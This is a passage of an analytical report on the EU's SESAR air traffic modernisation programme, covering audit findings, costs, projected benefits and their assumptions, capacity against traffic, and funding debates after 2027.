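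CANSO's estimate that those 343 projects bring €27.8 billion in benefits also calls for caution. Much of the delay saving credited to Common Project One comes from simulations that compare it with a future in which delays rise sharply without the investment. This saving can be real even if passengers wait as long as before, but nobody can check it against actual delays.

The projects should save 6.7 million tonnes of fuel by 2040, according to Kramer (2026) in *News and views of SESAR Deployment Manager #2/2026*. European flights burned about 65 million tonnes in 2023, so the total saving equals just over five weeks of fuel use at that year's rate.

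### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, has examined the programme twice. Its *Single European Sky* (2017) found that SESAR had improved coordination and was gradually delivering new technology, but was late and much more expensive than planned. The EU's commitment, which originally had a target date, had become open-ended. EUobserver's *Auditors* reports that the wider Single European Sky policy had missed its main goals on delays, fragmentation and costs, though the auditors thought the policy was justified as a way to tackle national monopolies.

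The first Master Plan set a cost target of €400 per flight by 2020, but the cost in 2023 was €1,077. Inflation explains only part of the difference.

The second audit, the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s regulation for the modernisation of air traffic management* (2019), examined deployment. It concluded that making functions compulsory had added value, but that EU funding was "largely unnecessary". The EU had committed €3.8 billion to SESAR for 2005 to 2020, including €2.5 billion for deployment. According to Science|Business, most of the funded projects would have gone ahead without EU money. The auditors also found poor prioritisation and too little protection against conflicts of interest.

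Providers recover most of their costs through charges on airlines. If a provider would have bought a system anyway, a grant mainly moves part of the bill from airlines to taxpayers and doesn't make the system arrive sooner. The case for a grant is stronger when a provider has to buy before its neighbours do and gets little benefit until they buy too.

According to EU Reporter, the auditors recommended focusing common projects more tightly, reviewing EU funding, formalizing the procedures for preparing applications, and properly monitoring benefits. The Deployment Manager supported the court's aim and pointed out that the rules had always allowed for a review, according to ATC Network's *New report acknowledges value of coordinating ATM modernization through SESAR deployment*. In its own review, the Commission found that the pilot project had helped deployment but the arrangements had shortcomings.

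Common Project One addressed some of these criticisms. It has a fixed final deadline, and trajectory sharing had to pass a readiness check before it became binding. However, grants still pay for a large part of the work, covering €1.4 billion of the more than €3 billion invested, according to CANSO.

### The ten objectives for 2035

The 2025 Master Plan adds ten deployment objectives, which build on solutions that were ready or that researchers expected to finish by the end of 2026.

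| Objective | Example of what it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Runway and taxiway alerts | Warn controllers of conflicting clearances anywhere on the airfield |
| 2. Cleaner airports and approaches | Steeper approaches, and taxiing with engines off |
| 3. Dynamic airspace | Redraw sectors as civil and military demand changes |
| 4. More automation support | Speech recognition, and one planner for two tactical controllers |
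| 5. Trajectory-based operations | Use aircraft forecasts in conflict tools and send complex clearances by data link |
| 6. Virtual operations | Let one centre take over another's airspace |
| 7. Better air–ground links | Add satellite and new ground-based data links |
| 8. Shared services | Run control software on cloud systems from several suppliers |
| 9. Leaner, tougher infrastructure | Keep a minimum ground network in case satellite signals fail |
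| 10. Drones and air taxis | Connect drone traffic services to air traffic control |

Some of these need no advanced technology. Under the fourth, one planning controller would serve two tactical controllers instead of one. Two sectors would then need three people instead of four, if the planner's tools saved enough work.

### What it should cost and save

The SESAR Joint Undertaking estimates the investment from 2025 to 2050 at €25.5 billion. Of that, €1.2 billion would go to finishing Common Project One, €11.4 billion to the ten objectives, and €9.2 billion to the last phase, from 2035 to 2045. The remaining €3.7 billion covers write-offs, mostly from replacing equipment early. These figures exclude research and running costs.

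Providers would have to spend €4.0 billion by 2029 and €8.3 billion in the five years after that. For 2020–2024, providers in a somewhat smaller group of countries planned €5.2 billion of capital spending in total, including buildings and towers. The planners nevertheless consider the new amounts broadly in line with past spending.

Against the €25.5 billion, the Joint Undertaking sets three benefit totals for 2050, each broader than the one before.

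| What it counts | Total by 2050 | Per euro invested |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefits: capacity, fuel, passengers' time and control costs | €318 billion | About €12 |
| The above plus the value of extra flights to investors | €427 billion | €17 |
| The above plus gains to passengers, suppliers, drone operators and others | €1,375 billion | €54 |

The plan's summary gives the last return as €53. This total includes €231 billion for drone operators and other new entrants, and €154 billion for suppliers, which is six times the whole planned investment. The €318 billion is a better guide to what air traffic management itself might gain.

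Even that figure rests on evidence of uneven quality. EUROCONTROL's Network Manager simulated European traffic to estimate most of the effects of the ten objectives. For the last phase, which supplies €151 billion of the €318 billion, experts started from the performance they wanted and worked backwards. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's companion document, they assumed that:

- traffic will grow by 57% between 2023 and 2050;
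- airports, approach control and en route sectors will all gain capacity at the same pace, so that none becomes a bottleneck;
- automation will raise controllers' productivity by more than it raises technology costs;
- the last phase will remove all the remaining fuel waste caused by air traffic management, although the performance report they used says this waste cannot fall to zero.

Most of the expected fuel saving depends on the last assumption. An average flight burned 6,400 kg of fuel in 2023, and the planners expect to save 600 kg of it by 2050. Common Project One and the ten objectives together would save 109 kg, and the last phase the other 491 kg. Most of the expected improvement in punctuality also depends on the last phase. The average departure delay in 2023 was 18 minutes, and everything due by 2035 would reduce it by less than a minute.

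The plan also says that saving 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 would equal nearly three years of European aviation's emissions, using an annual figure of about 150 million tonnes. However, the saving includes emissions from producing the fuel, and the companion document puts the 2023 total on that basis at 261 million tonnes. Measured against that total, the saving equals about a year and a half of emissions.

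The Joint Undertaking tested how far its results depend on some of these assumptions. A five-year delay to the last phase would cut the benefits by €36 billion, and halving its saving in passengers' time would cut them by €34 billion. The programme would remain well within profit in either case. A five-year delay is plausible, since the final date moved from 2040 to 2045 between the last two editions of the plan.

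### Capacity compared with traffic

In 2023 European centres handled 10.1 million flights, with an average en route flow delay of 1.82 minutes per flight against an EU target of 0.5 minutes. The Joint Undertaking estimates that the network could have met the target with no more than 8.5 million flights, so traffic was about 19% above that level.

Common Project One should raise this capacity by 34% by 2030, to about 11.4 million flights. The companion document's forecast implies about 12 million flights that year, so delays would probably stay above the target even if everyone finished on time. The ten objectives would raise capacity to 13.6 million by 2035, when the forecast implies about 12.9 million flights, so capacity would catch up with demand in the early 2030s. The plan's summary mentions faster growth, of around 5% a year until 2030. That would mean about 14 million flights in 2030,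 which exceeds even the 2035 capacity.

CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment*, however, cites EUROCONTROL figures showing that from 1 June to 15 September 2025, traffic in 42 countries was 3% higher than a year earlier but en route delay per flight was lower. CANSO credits investment, but one summer is not enough to establish this, because a mild summer after a stormy one would produce the same pattern.

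### The argument over causes

Supporters of the Single European Sky blame national fragmentation, which usually prevents a centre with spare controllers from helping a crowded neighbour across the border. Old systems make this worse, and providers have typically replaced them only every 10 to 20 years.

Providers put more weight on staffing. CANSO, their association, says they have increased the number of working controllers, but recruiting and training enough remains a huge challenge. It wants the EU to relax its cost targets so that providers can plan further ahead. CANSO's members have an interest in this change because it would let them spend more, but centres do need spare teams to split busy sectors. CANSO also lists the introduction of new systems among the causes of delay, so modernisation can temporarily reduce capacity.

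Airlines also blame controllers' strikes, which better software does not prevent. Bad weather is becoming a major cause of en route restrictions, according to the Master Plan, and the war in Ukraine has closed about 20% of the airspace once open to civil flights. Traffic that used to cross that area now has to share the remaining airspace with other flights.

These causes need different remedies. Shared systems would help where one country has spare controllers and its neighbour has too few, but would help little if both had too few. Better forecasts can reduce the disruption from a storm, but they don't create more room for aircraft around it.

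The EU's latest law leaves much of the fragmentation in place. In 2020 the Commission proposed that EASA review providers' performance. Regulation 2024/2803, which the European Parliament and national governments adopted on 23 October 2024, gives that job to a separate board that advises the Commission. National governments still choose who controls traffic in their airspace. This compromise allowed a reform to pass after years of disagreement, but cooperation across borders still depends largely on agreements between states and between providers.

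### Sharing data and moving control elsewhere

The sixth and eighth objectives would let providers work across borders without changing them. A typical centre today runs its own software on its own servers. Under the proposed model, a separate company or a group of providers could process flight plans and surveillance data and supply the results to several centres through standard connections. A centre could also buy its conflict tool from one supplier and its arrival manager from another, and update either without replacing the whole system. Providers and manufacturers signed a joint statement supporting this model in June 2024.

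Once two centres use the same data, either can control the other's airspace. If each has a team on duty overnight for five aircraft, one team could handle all ten, since a typical sector can take about 16. The other team could rest or work a busier shift. The receiving team would need radio coverage and a licence for the extra airspace. The same arrangement could keep traffic moving if a centre had a fire or a power cut. One controller in a remote room could also use cameras to run the towers of two or more small airports.

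A fault in a shared service can also affect every country that uses it. In 2023, one flight plan stopped both of NATS's processing systems because they ran the same software. If five countries had relied on that software, the same plan could have stopped automatic processing in all five, and none could have taken over for the others. A shared service would need a backup built differently, but NATS said such backups were too expensive for many of its own systems.

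### Paying for it after 2027

SESAR's research money comes from the EU's Horizon Europe programme, and its deployment grants come mainly from the Connecting Europe Facility. Both depend on an EU budget that ends in 2027. The Joint Undertaking wants the next budget to support both the last phase of research and providers that install new systems early. The Commission planned to adopt another common project in 2027, which would make some of the ten objectives compulsory by the end of 2035.

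Industry wants the grants to continue. *SESAR* (2024), a joint paper by the European aerospace manufacturers' association (ASD) and the providers' association (CANSO), argues that investments can take many years to pay off and that SESAR helps organisations install matching systems at the same time. The 2019 audit casts doubt on part of this argument, because it found that the regulation did more than the grants to coordinate investment.

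Grants covered nearly half of the first €3 billion or so, and covering a similar share of the ten objectives would cost the EU more than €5 billion. Limiting grants to early adopters would cost less and fit the auditors' findings better, but other providers would have to recover more of the cost from airlines. CANSO (2026) proposes changing the EU's rules on charges so that providers can invest more in technology and staff. This change would make them less dependent on the next EU budget, but airlines would have to start paying before most of the promised savings arrived.
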